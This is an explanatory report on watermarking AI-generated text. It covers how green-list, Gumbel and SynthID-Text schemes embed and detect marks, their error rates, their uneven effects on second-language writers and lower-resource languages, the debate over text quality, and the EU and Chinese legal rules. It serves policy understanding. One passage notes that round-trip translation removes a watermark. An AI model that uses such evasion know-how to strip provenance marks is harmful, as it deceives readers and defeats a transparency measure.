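# Watermarking AI-written text: its value for provenance and governance, and its unequal effects across language communities

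## Text watermarks and the purposes they are meant to serve

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words an AI language model picks. Readers cannot see the pattern, but a program with the right secret number, called the key, can test for it. AI companies add watermarks so that someone can later find out whether a particular company's model helped produce a text. In August 2026, the European Union's AI Act began to require companies that supply generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. That same month, Anthropic announced that its new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide, and described the method in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

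### How a key leaves a pattern

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed set of tokens, typically 50,000 or more according to *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in the set. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Because of the random draw, a chatbot usually words its answer differently when asked the same question twice.

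Anthropic gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "The weather today was cold and…". The next word has almost no chance of being "sugary", but "grey" and "overcast" are both likely, and few readers would mind which one appeared. Normally the software uses a random number to choose. With a watermark, it instead uses a number computed from the key and the last few words. That number might select "overcast" here, while the same key might select "grey" after different words, so the text as a whole does not favour either.

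Anyone with the key can later redo the calculation at each token of the finished text and count how often the token matches the key. Text written without the key will sometimes match by chance, but watermarked text matches more often than chance would explain. In one 36-token passage that Kirchenbauer and colleagues print, about 9 tokens would be expected to match by chance, but 28 did, a result that would happen by chance about 6 times in 100 trillion. Their method raises the odds of a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, while Claude's changes only the source of the randomness, but both produce extra matches that a detector can count. The check requires the text and the key, but not the user's prompt or another run of the model.

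The pattern can form only where the model has a real choice of words, and researchers call the amount of choice "entropy". After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", only "Mathematica" fits, so the key cannot affect the choice. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, Srinivasan (2024) describes a children's story as easy to watermark, computer code and mathematics homework as harder, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence as impossible. Short texts are also difficult because they contain too few choices to distinguish the pattern from chance.

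### From a 2022 proposal to a legal duty

The method goes back to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who described it in 2022, while working at OpenAI, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, built a prototype that needed a few hundred tokens for a reasonable signal. OpenAI's leadership decided against using it. Aaronson recalled in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that the main reason was fear that customers would leave for a competitor that did not watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, published their own scheme in January 2023. Google DeepMind's version, SynthID-Text, followed in October 2024, when *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reported a live trial over nearly 20 million Gemini responses in which the watermark did not lower users'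 ratings. Google now marks Gemini's text with it. The EU duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, and Anthropic chose a variant of SynthID-Text to comply. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed both its newest models and older ones such as Claude Opus 3 as watermarked.

### Labels, metadata and classifiers

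A watermark is different from a visible label, though people often confuse the two. A label is a notice for human readers, such as a line under an article or an icon on a picture. EU law distinguishes labelling from marking, which adds a signal for machines. The provider, the party that supplies the AI system, does the marking, and the deployer, the party that uses the system professionally, does the labelling. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, has a section for each. The labelling duty is much narrower. For text, it covers only publications that inform the public on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that meets those conditions can therefore lawfully print a watermarked article without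 a label.

Signed file metadata, unlike a watermark, is a note attached to a file. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its *Content Credentials* describes how software records statements about a file's origin, wraps them into a claim and adds a digital signature. Claude attaches such a note to the images it produces without changing the picture itself. Because the note consists of written statements, it can hold far more information than a watermark, but converting the file or taking a screenshot is enough to lose it.

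Free text cannot carry metadata. A PDF or a web page can, but when a reader copies a paragraph from it into an email, the metadata stays behind. C2PA's implementation guidance gives text as an example of a format that does not support embedding. According to the law firm summary in Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Code of Practice generally expects two layers of marking but accepts one for free-form text because such text cannot transport metadata.

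C2PA has nevertheless tried to attach metadata to plain text using invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 "variation selectors" that are invisible by themselves. There is one for each possible value of a byte, so a string of them can encode a whole metadata record and survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, a background note for Unicode's technical committee, object that the scheme breaks the standard's own rules for these characters. The scheme is also fragile, because any program that strips out non-printing characters deletes the record. Claude's watermark consists of the text's ordinary words rather than hidden characters, so it stays with those words when they are copied.

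A classifier is software that guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text. It needs no key and no help from the AI company, so a teacher can run it on an essay from any source. Anthropic gives AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly" as an example of a habit that classifiers can detect. Because classifiers rely on average differences between human and machine prose, they can misjudge people whose prose is unlike the average. Dathathri and colleagues warn that they may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than others. In early 2024 Srinivasan thought the tools too inaccurate to rely on and pointed out that OpenAI had withdrawn its own. Opinions of them have since improved, and by August 2026 Aaronson was sending colleagues who suspected their students of cheating to Pangram, a well-known classifier, as a first resort. A watermark test instead compares word choices with a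 key, so a stiff or formulaic style does not by itself raise the score.

Instead of watermarking, an AI company could store everything its models write and search the archive on request. Aaronson considered this in 2022 and saw two drawbacks. A search service might reveal what other customers had been using the model for. An archive also cannot distinguish text that only the model would have produced from text that anybody might write, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

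### What people want watermarks for

Aaronson proposed watermarks as a way to counter academic plagiarism, mass propaganda and the imitation of someone's style to incriminate them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted, among other things, to keep machine-written text out of the data used to train later models. The European Commission says the legal duty is meant to reduce the risks of deception and manipulation. These uses reflect five broader purposes: attributing authorship, verifying provenance, detecting misuse, informing readers and supporting human decisions. These purposes require different kinds of proof, but a detector produces the same score for all of them.

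Attributing authorship means saying who composed a text, which requires knowing how much of the wording and thinking came from the person and how much from the model. A watermark does not provide this information. Anthropic states that a detected mark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

Provenance is the record of where a text came from and which tools processed it. Keeping this record does not require settling who the author is, but a useful record should be reasonably complete. A watermark adds only the fact that one company's model probably handled the text at some point. Claude's mark does not identify the user or show what source material the model worked from. A negative result adds even less, because the text may come from another company's model, which has a different key, or someone may have rewritten it since.

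The most ambitious argument for watermarks is that they could counter misuse. Aaronson reasoned that nearly every harmful use he could think of depends on hiding the model's involvement, so a tool that exposes it would work against most of them. But people who want to hide the model's involvement will also want to remove the watermark, and Aaronson concedes that they can, for instance by translating the text into French and back. Proving misuse also requires showing what the text was for, which a watermark doesn't do, since a scam email and a hotel's polite reply to a complaint may carry exactly the same one.

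Readers need only to learn, while they are reading, that a machine wrote the text. Because a watermark is invisible, someone has to run the detector and pass on the result, as a social media platform might by putting a notice beside a post. In early December 2026, Anthropic was offering its text detector only to approved organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers. Someone without that access who received a suspicious paragraph in a chat group could not check it for Claude's watermark.

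Teachers, editors and employers may also use watermarks to make decisions about a particular person, and for these the error rate matters a great deal. Srinivasan doubted that even a 1% false-alarm rate would be acceptable in education. At that rate, a university that checks 20,000 honestly written essays would put 200 students under suspicion. At the setting that Kirchenbauer and colleagues analyse, the theoretical rate is 3 in 100,000, or fewer than one student at the same university. This is a strong reason to prefer watermarks to guesses based on style. But the figure covers only text without a watermark. A student whose teacher allowed the use of Claude for translation will hand in an essay that contains a real watermark, so the low error rate does not protect that student.

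### Two ways in which language matters

A watermark can work better in one language than in another. Dathathri and colleagues explain that detection improves with a text's length and entropy. Both can differ between two versions of the same message in different languages. A model may need more tokens for a sentence in Swahili than for its English equivalent, or have fewer good alternatives at each token. The provider also has to choose a threshold score above which the detector flags a text, and one that suits English may not suit Swahili. Where detection is weaker, a machine-written rumour is more likely to pass unnoticed, and readers of that language get less protection from the same law.

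A writer's language background also matters because it affects the kind of help they ask for. Two students might write equally original essays, but one grew up with English and asks Claude to correct the commas, while the other drafts in Vietnamese and asks Claude for an English version. According to Anthropic, the corrected essay may contain too few of Claude's choices for the watermark to be detected, while the translation is watermarked throughout because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same problem for press offices, whose human-drafted releases could pick up an AI signature in translation.

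If the course allowed both kinds of help but the teacher takes the watermark as proof of cheating, the student who drafted in Vietnamese is wrongly flagged for cheating, even though the detector correctly found a watermark. Second-language writers run this risk more often because they have more reason than others to ask for help that replaces whole sentences. A more sensitive detector would help the readers of Swahili, but it could make matters worse for second-language writers because it would also pick up the fainter watermarks left by lighter editing.

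## How a watermark is written into text and detected

Dathathri and colleagues describe a text watermark as having three parts. The first turns the key and the last few tokens into a random-looking number, the seed. The second uses the seed to help pick the next token, and the third scores a finished text for traces of those picks. The best-known schemes differ mainly in the second part. For example, suppose a model is completing Anthropic's sentence "The weather today was cold and…" and gives "grey" a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%.

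The seed comes from a hash function, a calculation whose result looks random but is always the same for the same input. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fed it one preceding token in their experiments, while the SynthID-Text experiments used four. If the seed depends on only one token, someone could collect a lot of a model's output, count which words tend to follow which, and work out part of the pattern without the key. A longer window makes this impractical, but each edited word then changes the seeds of more of the words after it. Desyatirikov (2026) notes in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that Anthropic has not disclosed how many tokens Claude's watermark uses.

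### The green list

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the seed to split the model's vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the tokens, γ (gamma), and the split changes with the preceding token. In the simplest version, the model may pick only green tokens. The watermark is then very easy to detect, because with γ = 0.5 a human writer would pick red tokens about half the time. But this rule ruins some sentences. For example, "Obama" may be on the red list after "Barack".

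The practical version favours green tokens without banning red ones. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Before these scores are converted into probabilities, the software adds a constant, δ (delta), to the logit of each green token. This multiplies the token's odds against any red token by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the probability of "overcast" rises from 10% to 45%. With the colours reversed, "grey" rises from 90% to 98.5%. If both words have the same colour, their probabilities don't change. Averaged over the four equally likely colourings, the probability of "grey" falls from 90% to about 83%, so the green list makes the model's most likely word somewhat less likely.

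To test a text, the detector repeats the split at each token, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. Chance alone would produce about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from γT. A z of 4 means that the surplus of green tokens is four times that size.

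With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens by chance, give or take 7. If it contains 128, z is 3.96, and about one in 27,000 texts written without the key would score that high. A 50-token text with 32 green tokens has the same green share, 64%, but chance would give it 25, give or take 3.5, so z is only 1.98. About one in 42 human-written texts of that length would score that high. These odds use the normal approximation. The exact binomial calculation, which *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) gives alongside the z formula, puts them at about one in 22,000 and one in 31.

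A watermark is easier to detect in longer text because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to length, while chance variation grows only with its square root. Quadrupling the length at the same green share therefore doubles z. At 64% green, a text needs a little over 200 tokens to reach a z of 4. A 50-token text would need 40 green tokens, or 80%, to reach that threshold.

### Gumbel sampling

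In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson calls his method the Gumbel Softmax Scheme. It does not change the model's probabilities and replaces only the random draw. The software uses the seed to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token.

Suppose r is 0.5 for "grey" and 0.9 for "overcast". The scores are 0.5^(1/0.9), or 0.46, and 0.9^(1/0.1), or 0.35, so "grey" wins even though its r is lower. Raising r to the power 1/p lowers the scores of improbable words much more than those of probable ones. "Overcast" would need an r of about 0.93 or more to win.

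Averaged over keys, the handicap gives each token its original probability, p. Since r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a token's score r^(1/p) is below x with probability x^p. The density of the score at x is the derivative of this, p·x^(p−1). The token's rivals all score below x with probability x^(1−p), because their own probabilities add up to 1 − p. Multiplying the density by this probability gives p, and integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives the token's total chance of winning, which is also p. "Grey" therefore wins 90% of the time, compared with 83% under the green list.

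Anyone with the key can recompute r for each token in a finished text. Text written without the key should have an average r of one half. In watermarked text, a token that the model gave probability p has an average r of 1/(1 + p), which is two-thirds for an even choice between two words and 0.91 for a word with a 10% chance. For a word that was certain, the average is one half, as in unmarked text. Aaronson also proved that the number of tokens a reliable test needs has an upper limit that depends on the model's average entropy.

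As a side effect, Gumbel sampling removes all the remaining randomness. With the same key, prompt and settings, the software picks the same tokens every time, so a user who asks for another version gets the first one again unless the provider varies something.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text, which Claude's watermark adapts, picks each token through a knockout tournament. The software uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round. It then draws candidates according to the model's usual probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. In a three-round tournament, eight candidates are paired off. The candidate with the higher first-round number in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The four winners then compete in pairs on their second-round numbers, and the winner of the third round becomes the next token.

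In a match between two draws, each draw has a 90% chance of being "grey" and a 10% chance of being "overcast". If "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so its chance rises to 99%. If the numbers are reversed, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", which happens 81% of the time. If the words have the same number, whether both 0 or both 1, its chance stays at 90%. These four cases are equally likely, so the average is exactly 90%. With three draws in a match, the average falls to 88%. Dathathri and colleagues describe larger matches as an option for providers who will accept some loss of quality in return for a stronger watermark.

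The detector looks up the 0s and 1s of the tokens that appear in the text and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Without a watermark, close to half should be 1s. One match raises the expected share of 1s to 62.5% when two words are equally likely, but only to 54.5% for "grey" and "overcast". Further rounds add evidence, but each leaves less randomness in the choice of token, so later rounds add less. Google's experiments mostly used 30 rounds. The software can work directly on the table of probabilities, which avoids drawing more than a billion candidates per token. With this method, watermarking made writing 0.57% slower on the test model.

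In Google's tests, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel sampling in texts of the same length, especially where the model had little choice of words. SynthID-Text also draws its candidate words at random, so repeating a prompt can produce a different answer.

### Text that leaves little room for a mark

None of these schemes can mark a word that the model was bound to choose. In the tournament, both candidates in nearly every match would be the same word, and under the green list a boost of 7.4 makes little difference to a word that is thousands of times likelier than its rivals. Kirchenbauer and colleagues express this with a measure they call spike entropy,

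S = Σ p / (1 + cp)

where the sum runs over all tokens and c is a constant that depends on γ and δ. When the green list covers half the vocabulary and doubles the odds of its tokens, c is 1/3. S is then 0.75 if one token has all the probability and nearly 1 if every token is equally likely. They prove that a watermarked text of T tokens contains, on average, at least (2/3)·S·T green ones. For 200 tokens, that guarantees 133 in the freest text but only 100 in the most predictable, which is what chance would give anyway.

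The z-scores in their printed examples vary widely. With a stronger boost, a passage about the Bee Gees reached a z of 12.7, while an ice hockey report full of scores and time stamps reached 2.4. A story from a local sports club scored −1.1, because the model had reproduced a human-written article almost word for word.

Facts and computer code behave like the hockey report, although Anthropic notes that the comments programmers write beside their code leave more freedom.

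A model asked to lightly proofread an essay may return the whole text, but it copies nearly every token from what the person wrote. Suppose it changes 20 tokens out of 500 and 80% of the changed tokens are green, about the average in the experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. If half of the other 480 are green, the essay has 256 green tokens and a z of 0.5, which is indistinguishable from chance. If the model had chosen all 500 tokens and 80% were green, z would be 13.4.

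The amount of choice also depends on the model and its settings. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer candidates for the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range further. Providers can offset some of this by raising the temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the candidates. Otherwise, text from a better model may need to be longer for its watermark to be equally detectable.

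### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Whatever threshold the provider sets, the detector can flag text that has no watermark (a false positive) or fail to flag text that has one (a missed detection). The detection rate is the share of watermarked texts that it flags.

Detectors often report a p-value, the probability that text without the watermark would score at least as high. Flagging every text with a p-value below 1% should therefore wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. *BiMark* (2025) explains that the p-value relates only to false positives, while the rate of missed detections depends on the model's entropy. A provider can therefore promise a low false-positive rate in theory without knowing what people will write, but it cannot do the same for the detection rate.

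Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how the threshold and the strength of the watermark, δ, affect detection. They had a small model continue about 500 news-like passages by 200 tokens each. With δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, a threshold of z = 4 caught 98.4% of the watermarked texts, and a threshold of 5 caught 97.8%. With δ = 1, the same change cut detection from 76.7% to 50.4%. Most of the missed texts had low entropy. With δ = 2, the detector caught every text outside the lowest-entropy quarter.

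The chance that a text is watermarked depends partly on how common watermarked text is, so a p-value of 1% does not mean a 99% chance that the text is watermarked. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 letters without a watermark and 100 with one, using a detector that has a 1% false-positive rate and a 98% detection rate. The detector will flag 100 of the unmarked letters and 98 of the marked ones, so slightly more than half of the flags will be wrong.

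The theoretical false-positive rate also holds only if each token's chance of being green is independent of the others, which is not true in repetitive writing. If the green-list scheme marks "Obama" as green after "Barack", it does so every time the name appears. Consider a 200-token human-written text in which a five-token refrain makes up half the tokens. For about one key in six, exactly four of those five tokens will be green. The refrain then contributes 80 green tokens and the other half of the text about 50, which gives a z of 4.2. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag the text, although the theoretical false-positive rate at that threshold is 3 in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once and using more preceding tokens for the seed.

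Their tests on human text produced no false positives at either threshold for these settings, but about 500 texts per setting are too few to confirm such a low rate. With no false positives in 500 texts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 3 in 100,000 at the same confidence level would take about 100,000 texts without a false positive.

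Dathathri and colleagues instead calibrated their threshold on human-written answers to English questions, setting it so that 1% of the answers scored above it. This accounts for repetition and other habits of real writing, but only in writing that resembles the sample. A threshold set on these answers may produce a different error rate on contracts, poems or text in another language. They also tested a detector that gives no result when the score is unclear, which can lower error rates on the remaining texts.

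### Whether the watermark harms the writing

Anthropic's announcement angered many users, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*. The technology writer John Gruber set out their objection most fully in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool should always choose the word that best suits the user. Because a watermark must sometimes make a worse word more likely and the best one less likely, he argued, it makes the text worse by definition. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism academic quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care At All*, similarly objected that Anthropic was treating words as interchangeable.

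Gruber explained watermarks in terms of green and red lists, and his argument has some merit for those. The green list takes probability from the model's most likely word, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that stronger settings produced less natural text. His argument is much weaker against SynthID-Text. One seed may lower the chance of "grey" to 81%, but another raises it to 99%, and over many seeds "overcast" appears no more often than it would without a watermark. An unwatermarked chatbot does not always choose its top-ranked word either. Gruber accepted this in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), noting that always taking the most likely word gives poor results. It is therefore fairer to compare SynthID-Text with an ordinary random draw, and for a single word the two are equally good on average.

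In Google's live trial, Gemini sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, and the researchers compared the ratings of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up share of all ratings was 0.01% higher for the watermarked model and the thumbs-down share was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Gruber replied that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. He is right that such ratings are too coarse to pick up small differences in wording.

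A smaller study is harder to dismiss on those grounds. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference in grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The answers were everyday explanations in English from Gemma 7B, a small Google model, so the result is little guide to fiction or poetry, or to other languages, where quality may suffer more. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but its announcement includes no figures or description of the tests.

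Two academics who helped to chair the drafting of the EU's code of practice also rejected the criticism. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises their comments to the news site Euractiv. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analysis at the University of Sheffield, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, so the drafters had discussed a threshold with major providers and settled on 200 tokens. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed. Their answer makes most sense for schemes that can trade quality for detection, because a provider would have to alter word choice more strongly to make a short text detectable. Schemes that keep the model's probabilities don't involve this trade-off, and their usual problem with short texts is that the detector fails to find the watermark.

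Researchers call schemes of this kind "distortion-free" or "non-distortionary", but the terms cover several different guarantees. The weakest is that each individual token keeps its original probability when averaged over seeds. A stronger one is that any whole response is as likely as it would be without the watermark. SynthID-Text achieves this by switching the watermark off whenever the same four preceding tokens recur within a response. Otherwise the repeated tokens would produce the same seed, the watermark would favour the same next tokens, and the text could fall into a loop. Google's main experiments used this version.

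The guarantee for a single response does not extend to a series of responses. Anthropic compares its watermark to a board game in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. They start from a randomly chosen digit, so the moves are effectively random. With a fixed key, however, the preceding words determine the starting digit, so when two answers reach the same words, the watermark favors the same choices for the next one. The answers are therefore more alike than they should be, even though each may be ordinary by itself.

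Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, notes that the supplement to Google's paper acknowledges this loss of variety. The supplement warns that it could matter where variety is important or where a system generates many answers and keeps the best. Keyvan also describes a small test by Natzir Turrado, a technical consultant, who asked a watermarked open model five times about a memorable trip to a coastal town. Four of the five answers opened in almost the same way. Five answers are weak evidence, but the supplement reports the same tendency. It affects a novelist who retries a prompt to get a fresh ending. It also affects anyone who repeats a question to see whether a model's answers agree, because the agreement may come partly from the watermarking key.

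Providers can reduce the problem by storing the word sequences from earlier responses and leaving repeats unmarked, but this requires more computing and makes the watermark harder to detect. Anthropic has not published Claude's rules for repeated sequences or for changing keys, so it is unknown whether Claude's watermark works this way. Desyatirikov cites studies of various watermarks that found losses in usefulness, poorer instruction-following or changes in a model's alignment. Outside researchers cannot measure such effects in Claude because they do not have access to the same model without its watermark.

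Even a perfect result in such a test would not answer all of Gruber's objection. He holds that only the user's needs should influence the words a tool writes for that user, including in a private conversation that nobody else will read. A watermark serves other people, who may later want to know where a text came from, and measurements of quality cannot settle whether that justifies putting one in every answer.

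## What the law requires and what AI providers have deployed

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that supply generative AI and organisations that publish its output. Claude's watermark is a response to Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The Act's preamble mentions watermarks, metadata, logs and fingerprints (condensed records used to search for known content). Providers may combine several methods, and the Act does not require them to use watermarks.

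The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains the Guidelines on how the Commission interprets Article 50. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they cover which texts need a mark in far more detail than the Act does.

### The provider's duty to mark

The duty falls on whoever offers an AI system in the EU under its own name. A bank that builds a chatbot on Claude and puts its own brand on it is therefore also a provider. The bank may rely on Anthropic's watermark, but it remains responsible for ensuring that the chatbot's output complies. Companies outside the EU must also comply if people use their system's output in the EU, although incidental or unforeseeable use alone is not enough. An article that mixes human-written and generated paragraphs still counts as synthetic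 content.

The law requires providers to supply a means of detecting the mark as well as the mark itself. Under Article 50(2), the two together must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. According to the European Commission, a solution is effective if people can use it to tell the system's output from other content. It is reliable if it correctly identifies unaltered output, and robust if it still does so after ordinary editing or a deliberate attack. It is interoperable if detection works across companies, so that a fact-checker does not have to guess which model wrote a text before choosing a detector.

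All four requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. This is a substantial concession for text, because no scheme can mark a word when the model had no alternative to it. A provider does not have to invent a better method, but it is not excused from using an existing one because its own engineers cannot install it.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July, gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems that were already on the market. The extension did not cover the other duties in Article 50, so chatbot providers, for instance, had to ensure from August that people were told they were talking to an AI. Providers do not have to mark text generated before 2 August.

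A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, which is €300,000 for a company with a turnover of €10 million. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build a system on their own model, as Anthropic does with Claude. Under the European Union's July regulation, the office can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores an information request or an order to correct a fault. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file a complaint.

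### The deployer's duty to label

Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell readers that a text is AI-generated, but only when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's examples are an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and a weather institute's AI-written storm warning on social media. AI-generated fantasy novels, private emails and notices on a company's internal network need no label.

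For the exception for reviewed text to apply, the reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. A spell-check is not enough, and neither is approval from an editor who has not read the text carefully. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to rewrite part of the text after the editor has approved it. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

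Because the two duties have different triggers, a text can fall under only one of them. The newspaper's reviewed summary has a watermark but no label, while the storm warning may have a label but be too short for a detectable watermark. A student's essay falls outside Article 50(4) because nobody publishes it. Any obligation for the student to disclose AI use comes from the university's rules, and the watermark in the essay is not evidence that anyone broke the AI Act.

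### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, turns the four requirements into specific commitments. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Following the Code makes supervision simpler, because the authorities concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. The Guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with those in the Code and warn that it may receive more requests for information.

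The Code's two layers of marking are digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Images, audio and video need both, as does text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document, while free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, needs only the watermark. A provider may also log its system's output, the alternative Aaronson considered in 2022, but the Code does not accept a log by itself.

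The Code requires a watermark in all text except passages shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words of English. The drafters judged that existing methods could not mark shorter texts with even basic reliability, and they expect the limit to fall as methods improve. The figure is reasonable for ordinary prose, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues got good results with passages of exactly this length, but the Code applies the same limit to formulaic writing. It also allows providers to restrict the detector to verified experts because the results may mislead. In languages that need more tokens to express the same content, the limit corresponds to less text.

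Signatories must test their marking and detection before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. They have to measure error rates on their own marked output and on other content, using samples that vary in length, size, diversity and meaning. They must then repeat the measurements on text altered in ways such as replacing words, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and translating into another language and back. They also have to consider attempts to copy a mark onto other content. The Code calls for low error rates but sets no maximum. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories may use their own.

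Neither the European Commission's Code nor the Guidelines calls for error rates by language. Suppose a provider tests its detector on 900 watermarked texts in English and 100 in Maltese, and detects 98% of the English texts but only 60% of the Maltese ones. The overall detection rate is 94.2%, even though readers of Maltese get much weaker protection. A supervisor could argue that "diversity" includes languages, or that tests represent real use only if they cover the languages in which people use the system. But the Code leaves this open and does not require signatories to publish their results. It does address language in its section on labels, under which deployers should take account of their audience's language proficiency and may use a national-language version of the letters "AI" where the law does not permit English.

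Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can adopt a standard interface that sends a query to the right company's detector, or set up a shared detection service. They can also use a signpost, a publicly readable mark that identifies which detector to use. A signpost is easier to add to a picture than to plain text, where it has to be encoded in the choice of words or in invisible characters. Until the companies connect their detectors, someone checking a paragraph of unknown origin may have to try each company's detector separately.

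### Text that needs no mark

The European Commission published the Guidelines on 20 July 2026. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, when all the language versions were available. Providers therefore had to start marking in August with guidance that did not yet formally apply. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted but gives no separate adoption date. It offers them in all of the EU's 24 official languages except Romanian.

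Article 50(2) exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The Guidelines also exclude some output from the Article's scope because it poses little risk of deceiving human readers. The main cases for text in the July version are as follows.

| Output | Mark required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected grammar and spelling, minor stylistic polishing | No | Standard editing or minor alteration |
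| Translation | No | Standard editing or minor alteration |
| Transcript of a conversation | No | Standard editing or minor alteration |
| Source code, including comments that form part of it | No | Outside the scope |
| Single words, image captions, interface labels | No | Outside the scope |
| Messages between AI agents that no person reads | No | Outside the scope |
| Summary | Yes | Changes the content |
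| Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes | Changes the content |

The exemption for short outputs is separate from the Code's 200-token limit. A 120-token reply to a customer is more than a caption or a label, so it is not clearly exempt. It needs no watermark for now only because current technology cannot reliably mark text that short, and that could change.

The European Commission includes "AI-generated translations of text" in its examples of exempt editing, in the same entry as grammar correction. This is the most surprising exemption, because the model chooses every word of a translation. Translation is probably exempt because a faithful translation preserves the meaning of the original, which is what the exception for minor alterations depends on.

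The Guidelines are stricter about labelling translations than about marking them. They give an AI-supported translation of a human-written article as an example of text that needs no label, but only if a person has reviewed the translation and someone holds editorial responsibility. A news site that publishes unreviewed machine translations about public affairs would therefore seem to need to label text that the provider did not have to mark.

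Polishing is harder to distinguish from rewriting. If someone asks a model to make a paragraph sound more natural, the result may keep every fact but change the style completely. One passage in the Guidelines says that editing goes beyond the standard kind if a material change affects "meaning, style or intent", so a change of style alone might require a mark. However, the Guidelines' example of rewriting changes style, structure and meaning together. The Guidelines leave doubtful cases to individual assessment.

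### Rules in China and the United States

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which have applied since 1 September 2025, explicitly cover text. Providers must put a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of the text, or in the interface around it. If users can download or export the text, the file must also contain the notice. Providers must also record the content's origin in the file's metadata. The Measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them, so text copied without the notice may carry no mark. Users can also ask for a version without the visible notice, in which case the provider must explain the user's own labelling duties and keep a record for at least six months.

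The Chinese rules thus make the provider responsible for visible labelling, which EU law leaves mostly to the deployer, and they cover much more text. A reader in China should see a notice on an ordinary chatbot answer, while the EU requires a hidden mark in that answer and a visible label only in certain publications.

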